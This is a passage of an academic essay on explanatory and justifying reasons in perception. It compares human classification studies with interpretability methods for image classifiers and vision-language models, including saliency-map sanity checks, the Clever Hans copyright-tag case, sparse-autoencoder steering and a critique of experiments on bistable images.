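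Murray and Gold (2004) raise two difficulties for the method. First, it was unclear how the resulting picture related to any particular model of how people see. They answered this only for "noisy linear amplifiers", which are, roughly speaking, systems that weight each part of a picture, add up the results and respond with some random error. The second difficulty, which is more serious for our purposes, is that people often respond differently to small, isolated fragments than to a whole picture. Someone who recognises goldfinches by their overall look may have to rely on separate marks when she can see only fragments, and the experiment would then measure a strategy it had produced. Reverse correlation reduces this danger by leaving the whole picture in view, although noise may also change how people look at a picture.

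Neither method requires a participant who can talk. Gibson, Wasserman and colleagues (2005) used Bubbles with pigeons that had learned to sort pictures of faces, and found that the pigeons used some of the same features as people. Engineers also hide parts of pictures to make some heat maps for image classifiers. These methods find explanatory reasons. A pigeon may respond to the mouth of a face without treating it as a consideration in favour of anything, so we cannot tell from the measurement alone whether the pigeon, or a person, had a motivating reason.

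### What people can report

People can often report the reasons they use deliberately. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers could say, at least roughly, how they weighted information, and attributed this to formal training in what to consider. A birdwatcher who has learned to check for a yellow wing bar, and does so before answering, can probably report that she did. If she weighs several named features against each other and pays attention to how she does it, the results on homes and films suggest that she may also know roughly how much each one mattered. She can usually say what counts in favour of her classification, though she could do that equally well for a label someone else gave her.

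She is much less likely to know about influences that nobody would think of as reasons, such as the order in which she saw two birds or her opinion of the person who pointed them out. The same goes for the visual details that let her recognise a goldfinch at once, especially if she has no words for them. She may still name the right detail, as chick sexers did when they said they looked at the bead. But when she recognises the bird immediately, "because of the red face" is a hypothesis about how she did it, and we have to change the face to find out whether it is true.

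## Explanations of image classifiers

An image classifier's explanatory reasons should be easier to discover than a birdwatcher's, because we can test the classifier on thousands of altered pictures and read every number inside it. Even so, some popular methods have produced convincing explanations that hardly depended on what the classifier had learned.

### Heat maps

The simplest heat map shows how much the score for a label would change if each pixel changed slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as:

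E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the list of numbers that make up the picture, and S is the score for the label. The gradient ∂S/∂x gives the rate at which the score changes as each number increases.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, one on the goldfinch's face with a value of 0.8 and one on the branch with a value of 0.1. The classifier computes:

S = 3 × face + 0.5 × branch

The score is 2.45. The gradient is (3, 0.5), so the heat map marks the face six times as strongly as the branch. Raising the face pixel by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the score, compared with 0.05 for the branch pixel.

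In a real network the gradient differs from picture to picture and can be misleading. Suppose the score depends only on the face and rises to 1.5 as the face pixel goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1.5 however red the face becomes. When the pixel is at 0.8, the gradient is zero, so the map leaves the face blank even though the face produced the whole score.

A method called Integrated Gradients avoids this problem. It starts from a blank picture, gradually raises each pixel to its actual value, and averages the gradient along the way. Multiplying a pixel's average gradient by its total change gives that pixel's share of the score. In our example, the gradient is 3 until the pixel reaches 0.5 and zero from there to 0.8, so its average is 1.875. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 1.5, which is the whole score.

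The gradient map shows how a small change to this picture would affect the score, while the Integrated Gradients map shows how the score came to differ from that of a blank picture. Either map could give an explanatory reason, but neither gives a justifying one, because the viewer can't learn from a bright patch over the face whether red faces are evidence of goldfinches and has to know that already.

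A heat map also doesn't show how the network uses the part it marks. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, presents two maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other marks the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look almost the same. If we saw only the first, we would probably think it explained the label "husky".

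### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on the classifier at all. They used a trained network, Inception v3, and a photograph of a junco, a small North American bird. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and redrew the heat maps after each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the trained network learned should change.

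The gradient map changed when the weights were randomized, and so did the map from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late hidden layer and gives a coarser map. But Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while it computes the gradient, gave the same map even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation, failed in the same way.

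The results for Integrated Gradients were mixed. The outline of the bird stayed visible after several steps, and the maps before and after remained similar if one ignored whether each value was positive or negative. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The two-pixel example shows how this can happen when a method multiplies the gradient by the picture:

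| | Face | Branch |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient × pixel, trained weights | 2.4 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, random weights | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient × pixel, random weights | −0.8 | 0.2 |

With random weights, the branch pixel affects the score more than the face pixel does. But the product of effect and pixel value is still larger in magnitude for the face, because the face pixel has a higher value. The map therefore shows the bird mainly because the bird is in the photograph.

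In a further test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. For these networks, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, as if its shape had mattered in the usual way. The researchers also found that an edge detector, which outlines whatever is in a picture without a classifier, produces images strikingly like some heat maps.

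Passing these tests is only weak evidence for a method, though failing them is strong evidence against it. Even a map computed from the weights by an arbitrary rule would change when the weights changed. Researchers still use the randomisation test and sometimes infer too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of classifier, finds that the maps change greatly, and suggests on this basis that the marked regions are the ones the classifier responds to. The test supports only the weaker conclusion that the maps depend on the weights.

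### One map, opposite behaviour

Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the shares of all the pixels add up to the difference between the picture's score and the score of the blank picture. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness does not guarantee that the shares accurately show how the classifier would respond to a changed picture.

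The problem already arises with a single pixel. Suppose three classifiers look only at the face, and each gives a score of 0 when the face pixel is 0 and 1.5 when it is 0.8. They differ in between:

| Classifier | How the score changes as the face gets redder | Face's share at 0.8 | Effect of slightly more red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises to 1.5 at 0.5, then stays there | 1.5 | None |
| B | Rises steadily | 1.5 | Raises the score |
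| C | Rises to 2.5 at 0.6, then falls | 1.5 | Lowers the score |

Completeness requires all three to receive the same share, so we cannot tell from the map which classifier we have. The theorem covers every method that is complete and "linear", which means that when pixels do not interact, each receives the share it would receive on its own. SHAP, another widely used method, has both properties. For any two ways a classifier might behave near a given picture, there are two networks, one behaving each way, in which such a method gives the pixel in question the same share.

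Suppose a user wants to know whether a pixel affects the score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that no rule based only on such a map guarantees a better balance between missed effects and false alarms than always answering "yes" or tossing a coin. The result concerns the worst case and assumes a fairly flexible class of models, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet. It leaves open whether such rules do better on the networks that people actually train.

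The researchers therefore also trained ten networks on each of several datasets and compared the maps with what happened when they changed the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Some simpler methods did better on tabular data, but on images every method they tried, including the plain gradient, was comparable to guessing. However, they tested one pixel at a time and varied it by up to a tenth of its range. People reading a heat map usually want to know about a whole region, such as the face, and these results do not show that the maps fail for regions.

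One recommendation is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the classifier on many altered inputs, much as researchers using reverse correlation show people many altered stimuli.

Researchers still do not agree on how to evaluate heat maps. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, reports disagreement about which tests to use and even about whether there is a correct explanation to compare others with. Oh also cites recent proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding explanations that are both simple and faithful is a computational problem that no known method solves quickly in every case.

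### The horse and the copyright tag

A heat map can nevertheless lead to a discovery. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older kind of system that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and then computes a weighted sum. Both were about equally good at recognising horses, scoring 81.6 and 80.5 out of 100 on the usual measure.

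The researchers made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the classifier one layer at a time and divides it among the pixels. For the neural network, the maps marked the horse and its rider. For the older system, they often marked the bottom left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small copyright tag. Nobody had noticed for almost a decade that the tags were distinctive of the horse photographs.

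The heat map alone would have been a reason for suspicion, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a photograph of a horse, the older system no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older system labelled the car a horse.

The explanation by the tag is more than a rationalisation because it makes predictions that could have been false. It predicts that the classifier will fail on the edited horse and that it will label the car as a horse, a mistake that nobody had yet seen. The suggestion that the classifier responded to the animal's shape also fits a correctly labelled horse, but it wrongly predicts that removing the tag will make no difference.

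The edits confirm that the tag mattered, but they don't confirm every detail of the heat map. Adebayo and colleagues note that in some simple networks, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation amounts to multiplying each pixel by the gradient. They found that maps of this type can keep the outline of the picture regardless of what the network has learned. A method with that weakness can still suggest a true hypothesis, but the evidence for the hypothesis comes from the edited pictures.

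The tag was the system's explanatory reason for many of its labels. It was also a justifying reason in a limited sense, because tagged images in this collection were more likely to show a horse. The tag is useless for recognising horses anywhere else, so the test score greatly overstated how well the system would do outside the collection.

Such cases are named after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand questions. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans had learned to rely on subtle expressions in the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it.

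Neural networks can make the same kind of mistake. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote a program that sorts heat maps into groups, so that people do not have to inspect thousands of them. Using it, they found that their neural network partly recognised aeroplanes by the margins that engineers had added to make the pictures square. In pictures of aeroplanes these margins were usually plain blue, like the sky. Filling them in differently strongly affected the network's scores. The researchers had already looked through the heat maps by hand without noticing this.

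### Models that decide through named concepts

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that for high-stakes decisions we should stop explaining opaque models and build models that people can understand from the start. Her best-known argument is about fidelity:

1. If an explanation matched a model exactly, we could use the explanation and would not need the model.
2. So an explanation of a model too complex to understand must differ from the model somewhere.
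3. If it is right in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and we may not know which.
4. So we cannot trust the explanation in any particular case, or the model on the strength of it.

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. The argument works well against explanations of that kind but is less convincing against one that makes a limited claim. For example, "Removing the tag changed the label" is true, even though it is much simpler than the horse classifier and could not replace it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, which also weakens the step from "sometimes wrong" to "not to be trusted".

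Rudin also argues that even an imitation of a model that always gives the same answers as the original may use different information, and so may not reveal the original's reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict whether someone will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. Her general point holds whether or not COMPAS uses race.

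She proposes instead to restrict a model's form so that people can follow it. She argues that this often doesn't reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age. Pictures are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself, but she thinks some kinds of interpretability are possible there too without losing accuracy.

One approach is to build the classifier around named concepts. A first stage scores the picture for "red face", "yellow wing bar" and so on, and a simple second stage computes the label from these scores alone. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, point out that the traditional version needs people to choose the concepts and mark them in the training pictures. Newer versions take the concepts from a language model, along with any biases it has.

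If the first stage gives "red face" a high score and the second adds it to the score for "goldfinch", the red face seems to be both an explanatory reason and a justifying one. But the score for a concept can carry information that its name does not suggest, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the second stage uses only one concept:

goldfinch score = 10 × "red face" score − 8.5

The classifier answers "goldfinch" when the result is above zero. Suppose also that goldfinches in the training pictures often sat on thistles, and that the first stage has learned to give "red face" a score of 0.9 when there is a thistle and 0.8 when there is not. The result is then 0.5 for the bird with a thistle, which is classified as a goldfinch, and −0.5 for the bird without one, which is not. Someone who reads either concept score will think that the classifier found a red face, although the thistle made the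 difference between the two classifications.

Rounding the concept scores to 0 or 1 before the second stage would expose this case, because both birds would then get the same label. It would not show which parts of an image raise the first stage's score for "red face", and these might include a red berry beside the bird's head. Only the last step of such a model is visible, so the concepts still need testing.

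Rudin also recommends reasoning from earlier cases. A prototype model does this by comparing parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures and adding up the similarities. It might label a bird a goldfinch because one patch resembles the face of a known goldfinch. The similarity does contribute to the label, so the explanation is faithful to that extent. But the network measures similarity in its hidden layers, where two patches may be close more because of their lighting than their markings. Gauker's account of seeing-as had a related difficulty.

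### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, the Munich philosophers Hornischer and Leitgeb try to define "reason" exactly for an ordinary neural network. They take a sample of correctly labelled pictures, run the network on each one, and record how active a given neuron is. The list of these activations is the neuron's "reasons vector".

They treat each picture as a possible situation, and a proposition as the set of situations in which it is true. "The bird is a goldfinch" is simply the set of pictures labelled "goldfinch". To find out how strongly a neuron counts in favour of the proposition, imagine someone who knows only that one of the pictures is in front of her and thinks each equally likely. The neuron's activations then change her probabilities:

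new probability of a picture = exp(activation for that picture) ÷ sum of exp(activation) over all pictures

This is the softmax function again, applied to one neuron across many pictures instead of to many labels for one picture. The strength of the reason depends on how far the odds of the proposition have moved:

strength = ½ × ln(new odds ÷ old odds)

The odds of a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and ln is the natural logarithm. A positive strength counts in favour of the proposition and a negative one against it. Because of the factor of ½, a neuron whose activation is 1 whenever the proposition is true and −1 whenever it is false has a strength of exactly 1.

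Suppose the sample contains four pictures:

| Picture | Bird | On a branch? | Activation | exp(activation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goldfinch | Yes | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | Goldfinch | No | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | Bunting | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Bunting | No | −1 | 0.37 |

The old odds of "goldfinch" are 1, since half the pictures show goldfinches. The new odds are (7.39 + 2.72) ÷ (1.00 + 0.37), or about 7.39. Half the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 1, so the neuron favours "goldfinch" with a strength of 1. For "The bird is on a branch", the new odds are (7.39 + 1.00) ÷ (2.72 + 0.37), or about 2.72, which gives a strength of 0.5. One neuron can therefore favour several propositions to different degrees, as neurons in real networks seem to. To interpret a group of neurons, we add their reasons vectors.

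Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy. They used 1,024 test pictures. Neurons in the early layers favoured or opposed each digit weakly, and neurons in later layers more strongly. The output neuron for each digit strongly favoured the proposition that the picture showed that digit, and the other output neurons strongly opposed it.

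They then intervened on a hidden layer. For pictures of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit and changed each activation from a to m − 3a, where m is the neuron's average activation. This reverses and enlarges the activation, so a neuron with an average of 1 and a current activation of 2 would go to −5. The network then gave a different digit for every picture except some of the 1s. In a harder test, they tried to make the network classify pictures of other digits as one particular digit by changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly towards it. This worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits, but less often for 3, 4 and 9.

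The second result is better evidence that the strengths indicate what the neurons do. Drastic changes to any 20 neurons might spoil a correct answer, so the first result means little without a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. Such changes are much less likely to produce one particular digit out of ten by chance.

Further tests produced encouraging results:

- Pictures of the same digit formed clusters when the researchers compared the activations they caused in the later hidden layer, though not in the first layer.
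- When they trained a network to strengthen the right reasons as well as to give the right answers, the harder intervention worked 60 to 80 per cent of the time for every digit.
- That network also resisted deliberately misleading noise better. At one level of noise it was right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 69.9 per cent for a network with ordinary training.
- In a language model that judged film reviews, changing ten positions in the last layer reversed about 98 per cent of the correct judgments.

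### What kind of reason a neuron gives

A reasons vector does not by itself give an explanatory reason. Its calculation uses the neuron's activations and the correct labels, but not what the rest of the network does with the activations. If we cut every connection that leads out of a neuron, its reasons vector stays the same, although the neuron can no longer affect any label the network gives. We need the interventions to connect the strengths to the network's answers.

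The strength is closer to a measure of justification. If a neuron is more active for goldfinches than for other birds, someone who knows this can treat its activity as evidence of a goldfinch. But how good the evidence is depends on the sample. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 for snow and −1 for grass. In a sample of two wolves in snow and two huskies on grass, it favours "wolf" with a strength of 1. In a sample with one wolf and one husky in each setting, the same neuron in the same network has a strength of 0. Someone with only the first sample would take the snow as a reason for the label "wolf", and would need the second to see how poor a reason it is.

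A neuron gives a reason of both kinds if it favours the right proposition in a suitable sample and changing its activity changes the label. Even so, the method does not provide motivating reasons. Hornischer and Leitgeb describe reasons as something an agent has, but the probabilities in their formula belong to an imaginary observer. We could compute a reasons vector for a thermometer from its readings on many days and find that it strongly favours "It is hot". That would not show that the thermometer treats its reading as bearing on anything.

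### Sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, some researchers prefer to break up a network's activity in a different way. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite the activity of a layer as a sum of a few features out of many:

activity ≈ (amount of feature 1 × direction 1) + (amount of feature 2 × direction 2) + … + a constant

Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the original activity accurately while keeping most of the amounts at or near zero. They then look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a name, such as "blond hair". The name is a hypothesis, because those pictures may have something else in common.

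Joseph and colleagues tested such features in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP can work as a classifier if we give it a list of possible captions and pick the one that fits best. They fixed one feature at a chosen value, which is called steering, and measured how the probabilities of a long list of words changed. Turning up one feature moved nearly all the probability to "dragon".

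A feature's steerability score is the sum of the squared changes in each word's probability. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it equally over four words scores about 0.25. Features count as steerable if they score more than 0.1, which excludes those that affect many words slightly. In one late layer, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11 per cent) were steerable, and across the deeper layers the share was between 10 and 15 per cent. About 100 features in that late layer were "perfectly" steerable.

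A similar share of ordinary neurons passed the test. The autoencoder's advantage is that it has many more features than the layer has neurons. Steering a sampled quarter of the features reached about 550 of 5,000 words, while steering a sampled quarter of the neurons reached about 50.

The other features may still be useful despite the low percentage. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some may work only in combination, and that the list may lack words for what others represent. A high score also doesn't show that a feature matters in normal use, because they measured its full effect by turning it up as far as it would go, perhaps far beyond its usual range.

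Turning off a feature that is already active is a better test of what produced a particular label. CLIP may label a picture "tiger" if someone writes the word on it, much as the older horse classifier responded to a tag. Joseph and colleagues made CLIP harder to mislead by suppressing the features that responded to writing, and did better than earlier defences. They also suppressed features for land and water to improve its classification of birds against misleading backgrounds. The suppressed features were among the explanatory reasons for the mistakes, and the researchers could tell that these features did not justify the labels.

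Steering can also improve a classifier without anyone labelling the pictures. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports better accuracy for a larger version of CLIP on all three sets of pictures tested, though the gains were smaller than for a less powerful version. Such gains show that the features affect the labels, but not that a person would recognise what any one feature stands for.

### Useful approximations

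The philosopher Will Fleisher has defended post-hoc explanations by comparing them to idealised models in science. A physics student who calculates how fast a sledge goes down a frictionless slope knows that no such slope exists, but still learns something about sledges. Similarly, an explanation might misdescribe a network in some respects and still help us understand it. On this view, even if Rudin is right that every explanation of an opaque model must be an approximation, that would not be enough reason to reject one.

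The comparison works only if we know roughly what the approximation leaves out and how much that matters. The student can add friction and see how the answer changes, but the user of a heat map often cannot tell whether it is slightly or completely wrong. A map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomised cannot be defended as an idealisation, because it does not approximate what the network learned.

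Oh's defence instead emphasises that scientists often use a classifier to learn about the world, a purpose Oh argues critics overlook when they ask only whether an explanation matches the classifier. An imperfect explanation can suggest a hypothesis, which scientists can test on the things being classified. Oh requires scientists to admit that the explanation is approximate and to check it against evidence, and limits the defence to predictive models in science.

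Chick sexing shows that this can work. Heimer Carlson's circles on the pictures of chicks were in effect heat maps of his classifications. They showed only where he looked, a limitation Rudin criticizes in heat maps, but they led Biederman and Shiffrar to the shape of the bead. If a heat map for a reliable chick classifier marked another spot, researchers could examine chicks there too. Anything they found would be true of chicks even if the map was an inaccurate account of the classifier.

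This defence does not help someone who needs to know why a classifier gave a particular label. The heat maps of the horse classifier revealed something important about the classifier rather than about horses. An explanation that is right most of the time can be very useful for finding such faults, and Rudin partly concedes this. She describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition, and says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem.

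Even if a heat-map method is right about 90 X-rays in 100, a doctor with a single X-ray cannot tell from the map whether hers is one of the other ten. She could ask an engineer to cover the word "portable" and run the network again. If the diagnosis changed, she would have a good reason to distrust it, but that reason would come from the altered picture, not the heat map.

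## Ambiguous pictures and stated reasons in vision-language models

If a doctor asks a vision-language model why it reached a diagnosis, the model will write a reason that she can read without an engineer's help. That reason may not be faithful to how the model reached the diagnosis. Bistable pictures make a useful first test of faithfulness because they support two answers. When a model calls the duck-rabbit a duck, the drawing can't fully explain the answer, since the same drawing also supports "rabbit".

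### What the models report

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested 12 models on 29 bistable pictures. These included several versions of the duck-rabbit, the Necker cube (a wire cube that can be seen from above or below), the Rubin vase (a vase or two faces in profile) and a drawing that can be seen as a young or an old woman. The researchers gave each model a picture with two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit", and calculated which label the model assigned the higher probability. Most models clearly favoured one reading, usually the duck, the two faces and the cube seen from above. When describing the pictures freely, most models mentioned at most one reading.

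The researchers think these preferences come largely from the language model rather than the picture. Some models that had learned from the same captioned pictures but contained different language models had almost opposite preferences for some pictures. Changes in brightness and tint had little effect. Most models kept similar preferences even when the strongest changes left only a monochrome image, and if the drawing was no longer visible, those preferences can't have come from it.

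But rotating the pictures changed the answers considerably more, although the labels stayed the same. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (2026) likewise found that small rotations shifted the balance between duck and rabbit in five multimodal large language models (MLLMs, here the same as vision-language models) of the LLaVA family. So the picture does affect the answer. The evidence about wording is also less clear than Panagopoulou and colleagues suggest in their summary, where they say that prompts and synonyms mattered more than changes to the picture. In their detailed results, seven different prompts had little effect on average, though a large effect in some models, and synonyms mostly had mild effects.

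The models often disagreed with people about which reading comes first, but only three people, all students, judged most of the pictures. A better comparison uses a 2012 experiment in which 70 people looked at eight versions of the Rubin vase. People tended to see faces in two of the versions and a vase in two others. The models favoured the faces in the first two, but also in two versions for which people had no such preference. They did not favour the vase in either of the versions where people did.

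A much larger collection, AmbiBench, appeared in 2026. *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026) reports that Ma and colleagues gathered 2,238 ambiguous images for it. They also found parts of one small model, InternVL3-2B, that seemed to help it switch between readings, and amplifying those parts raised its accuracy from 29 to 42 per cent. *AmbiBench Metadata*, the description published with the data, lists camouflaged animals, motion illusions and several other kinds of picture besides bistable ones. The reference answer for a bistable picture can be a pair, such as "duck; rabbit".

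A model that names both the duck and the rabbit can identify the two readings, but its answer doesn't show that it sees the drawing as either, because an aspect-blind person who had learned about the duck-rabbit could give the same answer.

*SemVink* (2025) tested vision-language models on 112 pictures that conceal words or objects. Leading models of the time identified between 0 and 5.36 per cent of them, even when told to look for something. After the researchers shrank the pictures, the models identified over 99 per cent. Since a smaller copy was enough to get the right answer, the models must have had the words and concepts they needed, and the failure arose in how they processed the full-sized picture. Shrinking a picture may help a model in roughly the way that stepping back helps a person.

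Panagopoulou and colleagues, Agate, and *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* all tested bistable images on fairly small models that anyone can download, none newer than 2024. The results are poor evidence of how the far stronger models of 2026 would answer. But researchers can examine the internal workings of these smaller models, as Agate did.

### From captions to features

Agate studied LLaVA-1.6-7B, which connects CLIP's image encoder to the language model Vicuna through a small network. The four-step experiment used 83 bistable pictures: the 29 from 2024, 53 from AmbiBench and one computer-drawn Necker cube.

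The model first captioned each picture 40 times, in response to "What is in this image?" or "Describe this image", which gave 3,320 captions. A second language model sorted them by which reading they expressed, if any. For 38 pictures, the captions mostly gave the same reading. For ten others, at least 95 per cent of the captions gave neither reading, for example by calling a Necker cube a wireframe drawing of a cube. Agate then asked "Is this an X or a Y?" about these ten pictures, and all ten got definite answers. For seven pictures, at least 70 per cent of the answers agreed, and for the other three, all Necker cubes, the answers split about evenly.

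In the second step, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder on the encoder layer from which the language model gets its information about the picture. To find features specific to each reading, such as features that respond to ducks but not to rabbits, Agate used unambiguous pictures, most of them made with an image generator, and kept the 15 best features for each. These features separated the two kinds of picture almost perfectly.

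The third step was to measure both sets of features on the bistable pictures. A set counted as active if its average activity was above a threshold. Both sets were active for 50 of the 69 pictures (72 per cent) that Agate could test in this way, including all 12 duck-rabbits, although the model nearly always called the duck-rabbits ducks.

Finally, Agate steered the model by adding the features for one reading to the encoder's activity at six strengths. Before steering, 11 of the 12 captions for the duck-rabbits contained the word "duck". When Agate steered towards "rabbit", up to 33 per cent of the captions contained "rabbit". But none of the captions for seven young/old woman pictures described the woman as young or old, whichever way Agate steered. Agate concludes that the image encoder represents both readings at once and that the part of the model that produces language selects one only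 afterwards.

### How many ordinary pictures would pass

The figure of 72 per cent depends on the threshold. For the rabbit features, the threshold was their median activity on pictures of ducks, and for the duck features it was their median activity on pictures of rabbits. About half of the duck pictures would therefore pass the threshold for rabbit features, and about half of the rabbit pictures would pass the one for duck features.

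Consider the 26 pictures of plain ducks. The rabbit features would be above their threshold for about 13 of them. The duck features would be above theirs for nearly all 26, because Agate chose features that respond more to ducks than to rabbits. So about half of the plain duck pictures would count as showing both a duck and a rabbit. This calculation is not in Agate's paper, but it follows from the definition of the threshold. (The share could be lower if the rabbit features were completely inactive for many ducks, since pictures that tie with the median don't count as above it.)

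The right comparison for 72 per cent is therefore about 50 per cent, not zero. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for each group.

| Pictures | Both sets active | Expected from the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Duck-rabbit | 12 of 12 | 6 |
| Necker cube | 13 of 14 | 7 |
| Young/old woman | 7 of 8 | 4 |
| Hidden face | 10 of 15 | 7.5 |
| Faces or vase | 7 of 16 | 8 |
| Schroeder stairs | 1 of 4 | 2 |
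| All | 50 of 69 | 34.5 |

The Schroeder stairs are a drawing of a staircase that can seem to turn upside down. In the first three groups, both sets were active for 32 of 34 pictures, which the threshold alone is very unlikely to produce. In the other three, both were active for 18 of 35, almost exactly what we would expect from unambiguous pictures.

Even the first three groups may have another explanation. Most of the plain ducks were generated scenes of ducks in ponds and fields, whereas the classic duck-rabbit is a line drawing. If line drawings of animals generally activate the rabbit features slightly more than pond scenes do, a drawing of an ordinary duck would pass too. Comparing the ambiguous picture with ducks and rabbits drawn in the same style could rule this out. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* uses this kind of control, but it compares the models' answers,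 not their features.

Another useful check would be to choose 15 random features for each reading and count how often both sets are active. Agate acknowledges that it lacks this baseline and that its results come from one model and one autoencoder.

The duck and rabbit features could also both be active but to different degrees, with the duck features far above their threshold and the rabbit features barely above theirs. The encoder's output would then already favour the duck, and the language model would only have to follow it.

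### What the steering shows

The 33 per cent of rabbit captions is four out of 12. There were already two at the three weakest strengths, so stronger steering added only two. Since Agate generated one caption for each picture at each strength, the difference could easily be due to chance. In a third group, pictures with a hidden face, steering towards the face raised the share of captions that mentioned it from 30 to 60 per cent. Steering towards the background reached 50 per cent, the same share as before steering.

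The result for the young/old woman is clearer, because steering never succeeded in either direction. It did affect the language model's output, since one caption at the highest strength described a large eyelash and a flowing hair accessory. But people who describe a picture have to name the animal, whereas they can call a woman "a woman" without mentioning her age. Panagopoulou and colleagues had already noticed that few models mentioned it. The difference between the two groups may therefore lie in what captions usually mention. Steering a picture of an obviously young woman would help to test this, because if its captions also left out her age, the same omission for the ambiguous drawing would tell us little.

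An even more useful test, which Agate does not report, would be to steer the model while asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" The model would then have to mention her age, and we could see whether the encoder's features influenced the answer.

The grouping of the pictures adds to the uncertainty. Agate says that the steering covered one group of each type, and presents the young/old woman as the type for which forced answers split evenly. But in its forced-answer results, only the answers for the Necker cubes split evenly, and four young/old pictures had a clear majority for one answer. So the experiment never steered the type of picture named in its main conclusion.

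### Whether the model sees-as only in its language model

Agate's conclusion is partly true, but the true part follows from LLaVA's design and doesn't need the experiment. The image encoder processes the picture without receiving the question, so its output for a Necker cube is the same whether the user asks for a description or asks "from above or from below?" Any difference between the answers must arise later.

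The encoder may still influence the choice between readings. If adding rabbit features to the encoder's activity does produce more rabbit captions, the balance of features in the encoder helps to determine the caption. The effect of rotation also suggests this, because rotating a drawing changes the encoder's input but not the question. The choice probably depends on both parts of the model, in proportions that may vary between pictures.

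The division between encoder and language model is also not the division between vision and thought or speech. The language model receives the encoder's output in hundreds of pieces, each from a different part of the picture, and combines them with the words of the question. Some of this processing may be more like the work of a visual system than like describing a picture. So Block's distinction between perception and judgment can't simply follow the boundary between two components that engineers joined together.

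Agate claims that the two kinds of question mirror Wittgenstein's distinction, but not that LLaVA experiences an aspect. On this view, a neutral question asks what the model sees, and a forced choice asks what it sees the picture as. But people's answers don't divide this way. Someone who has only seen the rabbit will say "a rabbit" in reply to a neutral question, and an aspect-blind man could answer "duck or rabbit?" by saying that the drawing would serve as either. Agate also connects the effect of the question with Hanson's view that what observers know shapes what they see, but Hanson thought that Kepler and Tycho saw different things before anyone asked them a question.

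### Does the question change what is seen?

Suppose a woman describes a Necker cube as a drawing of a cube, and a friend asks whether she sees it from above or below. If she says "from above", there are at least three possibilities. She may have seen it from above all along and not thought to mention it. The question may have prompted her to see it that way, as the birdwatcher's friend prompted her to see the clown in the goldfinch. Or she may see only a pattern of lines and be picking an answer to be polite.

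A forced choice can't distinguish between these possibilities in either a person or a model. Agate infers that the model had information about both readings available even when its captions mentioned neither. But if we ask "Is this a duck or a rabbit?" about a photograph of a teapot, the model may still choose one. We need to know how it answers when neither option fits before we treat its choices for the Necker cube as information about the cube.

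Random sampling is a simpler explanation for the even split on the Necker cubes than the alternation between two aspects that people experience. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and a program then picks a word at random according to those probabilities. With the same picture and question, the computation before the first word is identical every time, but the answers will still split about evenly if "above" and "below" each have a probability of about one half. When people see the cube reverse, by contrast, something about their state changes while the cube stays the same.

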